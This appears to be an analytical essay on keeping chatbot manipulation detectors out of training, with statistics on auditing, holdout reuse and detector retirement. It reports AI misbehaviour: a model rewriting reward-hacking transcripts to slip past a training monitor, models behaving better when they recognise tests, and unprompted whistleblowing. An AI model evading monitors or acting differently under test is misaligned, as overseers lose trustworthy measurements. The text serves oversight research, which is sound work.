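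Staff can also decide to leave a problem alone. Anthropic reports that it deliberately did not try to fix some issues, including whistleblowing (models reporting apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative), because it hadn't studied the causes well enough to fix them in a principled way. A company could do the same with a minor form of manipulation, but leaving one that harms users every day would be much harder to defend.

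### An owner and a register

Redwood Research guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the chain of thought, and that nobody was responsible for preventing this. The obvious remedy is to put one person in charge of the rule, who can stop a training run that breaks it and isn't also responsible for the model's launch date. When an outside reviewer asks whether the rule held, this person should check and then answer. Anthropic's first answer to METR shows what can happen when nobody has this job.

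The company listed its training signals when choosing its reserve. The owner can turn that list into a register by adding the exact fields that each grader, filter or labelling screen receives, the team in charge, and the date of the last check. Software can enforce much of this by passing each grader only the fields that the register allows, so that a forgotten setting leaves the reasoning out. A reserved manipulation judge can sit on a system that logs every call and that training jobs have no password for. The restriction should cover AI agents as well as staff, since an agent told to improve a chatbot's behaviour might find the judge in the codebase and reasonably use it. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more common as companies hand more development work to AI systems.

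The register should also cover the judge's explanations, because they may help a model evade detection more than the judge's scores do. To test its training monitor, Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. With one attempt each, the rewrites lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but none of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to ten rounds of five attempts, and the monitor's reasoning shown between rounds, about 40% did. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra attempts from that of the explanations. Still, a company that lets a training team read why its judge flagged each reply provides much the same feedback.

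### Random inspection

The simplest audit is to draw episodes at random and read exactly what the grader received. If a share q of episodes leak and an inspector reads n of them, the chance of finding at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The disclosed incidents would have been very unequal targets:

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance of a hit in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
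| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (roughly the first Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

At two minutes per sample, reading 100 samples takes a little over three hours, but reading 30,000 takes 1,000 hours, which makes reading by hand impractical for finding small leaks. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training.

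A clean result therefore doesn't rule out a large number of leaks. If 100 sampled episodes contain no leak, the inspector can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all episodes leak. In a run of ten million episodes, nearly 300,000 could still be exposed.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every leak they read. If they miss half of them, the chance of finding the 8% error in 100 samples drops only slightly, to 98%. But the chance is zero, however many samples they read, if nobody has told them that a grader shouldn't see the reasoning. This could have happened at Anthropic, and Redwood's estimate assumes that the inspector knows the rule.

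Choosing samples well helps more than reading extra ones. Leaks usually come from a faulty environment, so an inspector should read at least one episode from each environment. Suppose a company has 2,000 environments, and one that supplies 0.01% of episodes leaks every time. Reading one episode from each environment takes 2,000 samples and is certain to find the leak, whereas random sampling needs 30,000 for a 95% chance. It also matters which part of training the samples come from, since Redwood suspects that the end of training has an outsized influence on behaviour. If a leak affects 0.01% of all episodes, all in the last 1% of training, then 1% of the episodes there leak, and about 300 samples from that part give a 95% chance of finding one.

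### Altering the signal to see whether the reward moves

An automated test can cover far more episodes. Redwood Research suggests taking random episodes, changing only the chain of thought, and running the reward function again. If the reward changes more than it does when an unedited episode is rerun, the chain of thought is influencing the grader. A similar test for a manipulation judge would replace its stored score with the opposite one and recalculate the reward.

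When the reward comes from ordinary code, one altered episode per environment will often settle the matter, because any movement at all is a leak. Model graders are noisier, since they can score the same transcript differently twice. A useful measure, adapted from one that Redwood Research wanted OpenAI to publish, is

effect = (average reward with the signal − average reward without it) / standard deviation of rewards.

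If the difference between two scores of the same episode has a standard deviation of 0.3 on this scale, the company needs about 70 pairs of scores for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, and about 7,000 pairs for an effect of 0.01. Scoring 7,000 pairs by hand would be expensive, but automated scoring would cost little.

The result also gives a rough idea of the damage. Redwood assumes that weak pressure on many episodes adds up like full pressure on a few, so that

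equivalent number of fully exposed episodes = number of episodes × (standard deviation of the signal's effect / standard deviation of rewards).

A leaked judge that accounts for a thousandth of the variation in reward across ten million episodes puts about as much pressure on the model as 10,000 episodes in which the judge's score is the whole reward. Simple RL theory predicts this for small updates, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it, but nobody has confirmed it at the scale of a commercial model.

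An average can still miss an effect that appears only in rare episodes, so the company should also plant extreme cases. It could insert "I'll make her feel guilty so that she stays" into the reasoning of otherwise ordinary episodes, or set the judge's score to its maximum on harmless replies. If the reward doesn't change, a leak through that grader is unlikely.

None of this would catch a copy of the judge. If an engineer has pasted the judge's instructions into a new grader, training depends on that grader, so altering the original judge's scores has no effect. Searching every grader's prompt for wording close to the reserved judge's would find careless copies. It would probably miss a paraphrased one, so the owner also has to read the prompts of any graders that deal with users' feelings, trust or choices.

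### Internal rules and published commitments

All these checks depend on the company wanting them to work. If a chatbot fails its manipulation test three weeks before launch, the staff have a strong motive to make an exception and use the reserved judge in training. Outsiders would see only that the score had improved.

A company can quickly suspend an internal rule, but doing so is harder when many employees know what it has told outsiders. METR asked Anthropic to let staff see its checklist answers so that they would know what the company had claimed. It also asked whether anyone had reported a problem. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. Such reporting works only if the people who would notice a breach know that the rule exists.

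Publishing the rule lets outsiders compare it with what the company does. Anthropic states that it does not directly train against its training monitors, alignment audits or deployment monitors. The statement doesn't mention manipulation detectors, but it may cover some of them, because Anthropic audited Opus 4 for sycophancy and for attempts to push users towards particular views, and may do the same in later audits. However, the statement describes how the company trained one model and doesn't commit it to training the next one the same way. The word "directly" also allows the indirect influence that the company openly describes.

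Anthropic's risk reports give some evidence of how well such promises last. The company had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 and, in April 2026, a comparable report for Mythos Preview. It is encouraging that the reporting continued under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. But a company can rewrite its own policy, so a promise about detectors should include advance notice of any change and an account of which models the old promise covered.

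A company that wanted to make a checkable promise about manipulation could publish these things:

- the kind of manipulation each reserved detector covers, and a hash of its prompt and version (a short code that changes if anyone alters them)
- the uses it rules out, including data filtering, choosing between checkpoints and help for labellers
- the number of episodes it inspected for each model, how it chose them, and the results of the altered-signal test
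- what it will do after a breach, such as disclosing it within 30 days and no longer presenting that detector's scores as held-out evidence

The hash lets the company prove later that it didn't replace the detector, without revealing the prompt in advance. The hash can't prove that nobody trained on the detector.

Under the commitment, a leak that the company finds and reports should carry much milder consequences than one that somebody else uncovers. If admitting a leak hurts a company far more than hiding one, its staff will learn not to look for leaks. The public knows about the leaks at Anthropic and OpenAI largely because the companies reported them, and Redwood thanked both for doing so.

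### Giving the detector to someone else

A company can't train on a manipulation detector it doesn't have, so an outside evaluator could build one and keep its prompt, labels and test conversations private. The evaluator would tell the company only whether a model passed, perhaps with a broad category such as "pressure at the end of conversations". This removes most of the ways scores could leak into training by accident, and much of the temptation to train on them.

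If the evaluator sends its test conversations to the model through the company's servers, the company can record them. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator would have to trust the company unless it could inspect the logs. The evaluator could instead run the model on hardware it controls, but companies will resist this because a leaked copy of a leading model would be very costly. Or the company could hand over a random sample of real conversations, with users' personal details removed, for the evaluator to score privately. The company then never sees a test prompt, and the results reflect how people use the chatbot, although the evaluator has to trust that the sample is random.

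Outside reviews have been useful even when the reviewers did not hold a detector. A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to correct its answer about Opus 4. METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of two successive versions of the risk report for Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences between the versions, which makes it harder for a company to revise a claim quietly. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its report and added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

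These reviewers nevertheless depended on the companies for nearly everything they knew. METR wanted to test whether Anthropic's checklist answers were accurate by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, and had interviewed one at the time of writing. It found no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not publish the answers, and Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, though it made no changes. Redwood Research judged OpenAI's evidence by several standards of trust. It concluded that the case looks very reasonable to readers who give the company the benefit of the doubt, but is "absolutely not convincing" if they assume the company picked its evidence to reassure them.

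An evaluator that holds a manipulation detector would be less dependent on the company, provided the contract protects the evaluator. The contract should specify in advance how often the evaluator gets access and which results it will publish whatever they show. It should also let the company review the text for confidential details but not for conclusions. Payment shouldn't depend on the results. An evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has some reason to be lenient, which is an argument for having an industry fund or a public body pay.

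Custody also has a downside for users, because a company that learns only "fail" will take longer to find the cause than one that can read the flagged conversations. The evaluator could release a few examples and then retire them from the test, or the company could keep a second detector of its own for diagnosis. Even if the company sees only a pass or fail, repeated submissions would still select for manipulation that the private detector misses.

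### Law

A developer can drop any of these arrangements on its own except a legal duty. The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation doesn't require companies to keep any detectors out of training. A company could train on every detector it owns and still comply, if the training prevented harmful manipulation.

A law that did require it would have to define what counts as training against a detector. It would face the same borderline cases as a company's own evaluation-only rule, such as an engineer who remembers last month's result while choosing training data.

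A duty to disclose looks more workable. Regulators could require large developers to keep a register of reward inputs, to say which manipulation measures influenced training and which did not, and to let an inspector draw the samples. Checking these factual statements would be much easier than judging whether a training method was wise. Regulators could then penalize false statements and missing records, while a company could still train on its detectors if it did so openly. Deliberate breaches might be easier to find than accidental ones, because a company that wants a noticeably better score would probably have to use the detector in a sizable share of its training, and a few hundred random samples would likely reveal that.

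## Reading, renewing and retiring a held-out detector

A held-out detector becomes less informative with use, even if nobody trains on it and nothing leaks. Whenever a company uses the detector's scores to help choose which model to release, it favours models that happen to score well. The test conversations also go out of date as copies reach training data, models learn to recognise them, and chatbots pick up habits that the detector's designers never considered. A company can slow this decline, but it should expect to replace every detector eventually.

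### Choosing the best of ten

The best of ten equally manipulative checkpoints looks better than it is through luck, as the earlier example with 200 conversations showed. When manipulation is rarer, the error stays large even in a bigger test. If each checkpoint manipulates users in 2% of conversations and a perfect detector reads 1,000 of them, the standard error of a reading is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.44 percentage points.

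On average, the lowest of ten readings falls about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate, so the best checkpoint's reading should be about 1.3%, again about a third too low. With 100 checkpoints, the lowest reading would be about 1%.

Choosing by score still helps when the checkpoints' true rates differ. If those rates vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.44 points, the best-scoring of ten checkpoints will have a measured rate of about 1.0% and a true rate of about 1.5%, so half of the apparent improvement is real.

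Running the detector again on new conversations corrects for luck, and the result is the figure to publish. It cannot correct a more serious error, which is choosing a checkpoint because the detector misses more of its manipulation. For example, all ten checkpoints might still manipulate in 2% of conversations, but five might have drifted towards tactics the detector often misses. If the detector catches 40% of the manipulation in those five and 80% in the others, it will flag about 0.8% of conversations from the first group and 1.6% from the second. The company will almost certainly choose a checkpoint from the first group, and a thousand new conversations will give about 0.8% again. Only people who label the replies themselves would find the manipulation the detector missed.

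### What the theory of holdout reuse permits

A holdout set can give inflated scores if analysts use it repeatedly. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated records with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They put 10,000 records in a training set and 10,000 in a holdout. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had used the holdout to help choose the attributes. A chatbot team would make the same mistake if it tried hundreds of small changes on one set of test conversations, kept those that seemed to help, and then measured the combined result on the same set.

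The damage depends on how much the team learns from each reading. Dwork and colleagues prove that if everything the team has learned fits in k bits, the probability of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, this gives

P(reading is wrong by more than τ) ≤ 2 × H × exp(−2τ²n),

where n is the number of conversations and H is the number of different histories of answers the team could have received. For a reading within 5 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, after 20 earlier readings on the same conversations, the bound requires:

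| What the team learned from the 20 readings | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 740 |
| Pass or fail, with the test withdrawn after a second fail | 1,800 |
| Pass or fail every time | 3,500 |
| The exact score every time | 43,000 |

Twenty fresh tests of 740 conversations each would take 14,800 conversations. Reusing one set takes fewer if the team learns only whether it passed or failed, and more if it sees exact scores. A tolerance of 5 points is too coarse for a manipulation rate of 2%, and a tolerance of 1 point needs at least 25 times as many conversations. However, the bound is for the worst case and is loose for rare behaviour, so the ratios between the rows are more useful than the numbers themselves.

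Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that could run on a company's server. Engineers would use one set of test conversations freely, while the server kept another sealed. When they asked about a new model, the server would compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the scores roughly agreed, it would return only the score on the open set. If they differed by more than a threshold, it would return the score on the sealed set with random noise added. After returning a fixed number of these noisy scores, it would stop answering.

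In theory, the number of questions engineers can ask grows exponentially with the size of the sealed set, provided the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on disagreements as the method's main limitation. In practice, the constants are a bigger obstacle. For 100 questions, a budget of five and an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, the theorem needs about 28 million conversations. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment, and those settings were enough to prevent the false 63%.

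*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. After k submissions scored on n examples, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, which hardly changes as submissions accumulate.

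To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt submitted random answers, kept the submissions that scored above chance, and combined them by majority vote. The combination scored far above chance on a leaderboard based on 4,000 answers, but only slightly too high on the Ladder. On 1,785 submissions from a real competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two methods gave nearly the same rankings. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild because participants check only whether a new entry is well above their previous best, which amounts to applying the Ladder's rule themselves.

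A company could apply the rule to its checkpoints. If the current model's reading is 2% and the margin is one point, a checkpoint that is no better has about a 1% chance of a reading of 1% or less, so ten such checkpoints have only about a 10% chance of producing a new score. All the company's teams should share one record of readings, because *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

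These guarantees apply only to sampling error. A reading will match the detector's average on new conversations from the same source, even if the detector's verdicts are wrong. In the example with two kinds of checkpoint, the Ladder would report the detector's average of 0.8% for a model that manipulates in 2% of conversations.

### Test conversations in the training data

Published test material can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 4, for example, learned from published transcripts to play a deceptive AI. A company can check for this by having the same people write two sets of test conversations at the same time and publishing only one. If the detector flags 0.5% of a later model's conversations on the published set and 2% on the unpublished set, with 1,000 conversations in each, the gap is about three standard errors and contamination is a likely explanation.

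Another check has the model continue a text. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 write the user's next message in transcripts from its misalignment tests. The invented user sometimes remarked that this was a test, and in rare cases wrote instructions for grading the conversation. Anthropic saw similar results in training environments about users' wellbeing. When the model instead wrote an analysis of a personal or sensitive conversation, it often assessed the reply for sycophancy.

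This doesn't prove that test data had leaked, since the model could have learned from ordinary training that such conversations often come with a grader. But it is a problem for a manipulation detector, because a scripted conversation with a lonely user is the kind of text the model would associate with a grader.

### Models that recognise a test

Training data can make a test unreliable even when it includes none of the test's items. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave and were very similar to some the company had used in training. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of the scenarios it showed what researchers call evaluation awareness, saying that the situation looked like a test.

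It also appeared in tests that resembled the training data less closely. Sonnet 4.5 refused to take part or said it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits. In one clumsy test of political sycophancy, a simulated user kept reversing his opinions, and the model objected, "This isn't how people actually change their minds." The UK's AISI found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 16.6% of AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic suspects the cause was safety training that had expanded to cover behaviours like those in the tests.

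To test whether this awareness improved the results, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns in the model's activations associated with tests, fiction or fake content. They suppressed one pattern at a time while the model worked through the 100 scenarios. Suppressing several of the patterns raised the misbehaviour rate from zero to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8% or 9%. Suppressing random patterns produced no misbehaviour. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without suppression. In a separate test about financial crimes, where Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test only 10% of the time, suppression made no difference. Awareness therefore seems to explain part of the improvement over Sonnet 4. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the card in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also concludes that awareness isn't the main explanation, because the model improved in situations it could not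 have told apart from real use.

These scenarios involved sabotage and fraud, which look much more contrived than a user saying goodbye. The closest evidence on manipulation comes from Opus 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it pushed back less clearly against users who believed impossible things, and more often failed to tell users that its instructions encouraged deception. Suppressing random patterns sometimes changed the scores just as much, so Anthropic considers a severe effect unlikely.

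Models' awareness of being tested has been hard to remove. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic took out the training environments that it suspected of causing this awareness. It deliberately did not train the model to stop mentioning tests, because that might have removed the company's easiest way to measure awareness without removing the awareness itself. AISI found that an early version mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 (12.7% against 26.5%, without written reasoning), yet was slightly better at identifying tests when asked. By the end of training, Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. More recently, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's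 alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

Discarding the conversations in which a model mentions a test doesn't remove the bias caused by models behaving better when they recognise one. Suppose a chatbot manipulates users in 0.5% of the conversations it recognises as tests and 2% of all others. It recognises 60% of test conversations and says so in a third of those. The detector will then measure a manipulation rate of 1.1%, and excluding the conversations in which the chatbot mentions the test raises this only to 1.25%.

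*When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that a model that wants to appear safe has a lasting advantage, because recognising a test is easier than disguising one. It adds that the model can behave well until it sees convincing evidence that the situation is real. Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 wanted to fool anyone, and suspects that recognising a test merely reminded it of its principles. The motive doesn't matter when interpreting a manipulation detector's results, because users get worse treatment than the test suggests either way.

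The most direct remedy is to run the detector on a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed. Before release, the company can imitate a method from the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). AISI reran real coding tasks from its own staff through its testing software to see whether a model could tell from the software that it was being tested. A chatbot company could rerun the openings of real conversations in the same way, then ask the model which conversations are tests. If the model does no better than chance, the company has some reassurance that it can't tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, could help compare models.

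### Manipulation the detector doesn't cover

Removing one fault can produce another that the old test doesn't measure. As Sonnet 4.5 became less sycophantic, Anthropic noticed that it had started to contradict people too readily. When a user claimed that 10% of Americans were deficient in vitamin D, the model put the figure at 25% to 40%. When the user claimed 70%, it put the figure at 5% to 25%. Both replies might score well with a sycophancy judge, although the model was apparently changing its facts to oppose the user. Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, its term for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Neither habit is clearly manipulation, but a company that looked only at its sycophancy score would have missed both.

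A detector can also stop being useful when models no longer show the behaviour it was built to detect. Anthropic's best tests of whether a model's reasoning reflects its real motives relied on subtle misbehaviour that its newer models rarely show, so the company no longer considers the results meaningful. Similarly, a manipulation judge built around guilt appeals would become useless if chatbots stopped making them. Its score would stay near zero even if chatbots pressured users in some newer way, perhaps through a memory feature that didn't exist when the judge's developers wrote the tests.

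The only general protection is for people to read replies the detector did not flag. If they read 1,000 at random and find no manipulation, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of unflagged replies.

### How often to read the detector

If a company reads its detector only at the end of training, it may discover a problem weeks after it began. It may also fail to notice that the detector has become less reliable. Frequent readings help with both problems, but they tempt engineers to adjust the training until the score falls.

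The company can avoid much of this conflict by saving the chatbot's replies to a fixed set of conversations every week without scoring them. If the final reading is bad, the owner of the detector can then score the saved replies to find out when the problem started. Since nobody saw these scores during training, they could not have influenced it.

When the risk is too high to wait, the owner can score the replies each week and tell the team only if the result crosses a limit. This reveals much less than reporting every score, because an alarm that can go off at most once in 20 weeks carries fewer than five bits of information, while 20 exact scores, each from 1,000 conversations, can carry about 200.

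Frequent readings make at least one false alarm more likely. If each weekly reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 weeks is 64%. Confirming each alarm on a second set of conversations reduces this to about 5%. The readings also need to be large enough to show a gradual change. A company needs about 3,800 conversations in each of two readings to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, so two large readings are more useful than a dozen small ones.

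For most training runs, a reasonable plan is one alarm-only reading about halfway through and a full reading before release. More readings make sense when the company has changed the reward in ways that could encourage manipulation, such as adding users' thumbs-up ratings. The company should fix the number of readings in advance, because a team that can request another reading will tend to do so after a disappointing result and stop after a good one.

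### When the detector fires

The company should first repeat the reading on new conversations and have people label a sample of the flagged replies. If the labelers confirm far fewer of the flags than before, the detector may be flagging more harmless writing, and the model may not have become worse.

Blocking the release does the least damage to the detector, because the training team learns only that the model failed. The next reading is still trustworthy if the next model is substantially different, but much less so if the team resubmits slight variations. Suppose the company releases a model only if the detector flags 2% or less of 1,000 conversations, and every variation has a true rate of 3%. Each variation has about a 3% chance of passing by luck, so after ten attempts there is a nearly 30% chance that at least one has passed. Requiring a passing model to pass again on new conversations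 removes most of this risk.

If the company investigates the cause, somebody has to read the flagged conversations, which can then no longer serve as held-out data. The owner can keep part of the test unseen by dividing it in half before anyone reads it. Suppose the detector flags 6% of conversations in each half, and engineers study only one half before making a repair. If both halves then fall to 1%, the repair has probably dealt with the cause. If the half they studied falls to 1% but the unread half falls only to 5%, they have mostly fixed the examples they saw. Anthropic responded to evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 with this kind of investigation. Because it removed suspected causes and didn't train against the model's remarks about being tested, the later figures could still show that the repair had only partly worked.

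Restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a changed method takes more computing time, but it discards habits that the model learned after that point. The next reading is as informative as the first reading of a new model, provided the company chose the checkpoint because it came before the suspected cause entered training. If the company scores every checkpoint and restarts from the one with the lowest score, it is again using the detector to select a model. An early checkpoint may also contain the habit at a rate too low to detect. And if the company changes only the random seed, a better reading may be due to luck.

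The company can also train on the flagged conversations. This may be the quickest way to help users, but low scores from that detector will then be weak evidence that the model manipulates less, so the company needs a replacement before training starts. Testing the replacement is easier then, while the model still produces plenty of manipulative replies. The company should also run both detectors on the old model to get a baseline for the new one. If the old detector flags 2% of replies and the new one flags 3% of the same replies, a rate of 1% from the new detector after training means detected manipulation has fallen by two thirds. Comparing that 1% with the old detector's 2% would wrongly suggest that it had fallen only by half.

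The earlier argument for training on frequent, minor manipulation therefore applies only if the company has a tested replacement detector. If the detector finds rare, serious manipulation, such as encouraging gamblers, the company should block the release and look for the cause without training against its most reliable detector, which it will need to check whether the problem is gone.

### A maintenance schedule

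A company that releases a major model every few months could organise the work like this:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Fix the detector's version, the limit for release and the number of readings |
| During training | Save replies every week; take one alarm-only reading |
| Before release | Reset the threshold, collect fresh human labels, check whether the model recognises the tests, then take the full reading |
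| Each month after release | Run the detector on real conversations and have people read some that it didn't flag |
| Before the next model | Decide whether to keep the detector, and start running its replacement alongside it |

To reset the threshold, staff collect harmless replies from the new model and choose the score that only a fixed share of them, say 5%, exceed. With 1,000 harmless replies, the true false positive rate will be within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%. A new threshold can correct for evasion but not for degradation, whether from spillover or representation drift. For one generation of models, the company should publish readings at both the old and new thresholds so that outsiders can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the threshold.

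Human labels have to cover both flagged and unflagged replies. Suppose a detector flags 3% of replies and people confirm 120 of a sample of 200 flags. Confirmed manipulation then makes up 1.8% of all replies. If people also find two manipulative replies among 1,000 unflagged ones, the detector has missed about another 0.2%, for a catch rate of 90%. With only two missed cases, though, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Labelling more unflagged replies narrows this range far more than labelling extra flags. Concentrating on replies that scored just below the threshold is most efficient, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling and some labels still go to low-scoring replies, where a new tactic would be.

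The company should write down its reasons for retiring a detector before it needs them. Sensible reasons include a catch rate below 70% on fresh labels, a model that can reliably pick out the test conversations, staff having read more than half of the test, and several generations of models all scoring close to zero. Anthropic stopped reporting full results from one of its own test suites for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model often said that it recognised the tests, and because the suite consisted of many variants of three scenarios, Anthropic assumed that it had also recognised the others without saying so.

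Variety therefore keeps a test useful for longer and makes its readings more precise. For example, 1,000 conversations from only three situations provide about as much information as ten unrelated conversations if results within a situation have a correlation of 0.3.

A retired detector can move into training once its replacement has run beside it for a full generation and has caught manipulation that the old one missed. A company can rotate three detectors, one in training, one held out and one in preparation, moving each to its next role when a new generation begins. The rotation fails if all three are built from the same labels or base model.

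The retired detector still has one use in evaluation. Once a model has been trained against it, a low score is weak evidence that the model doesn't manipulate, but a sudden rise is a warning that the model has gone back to manipulation that training was supposed to remove.
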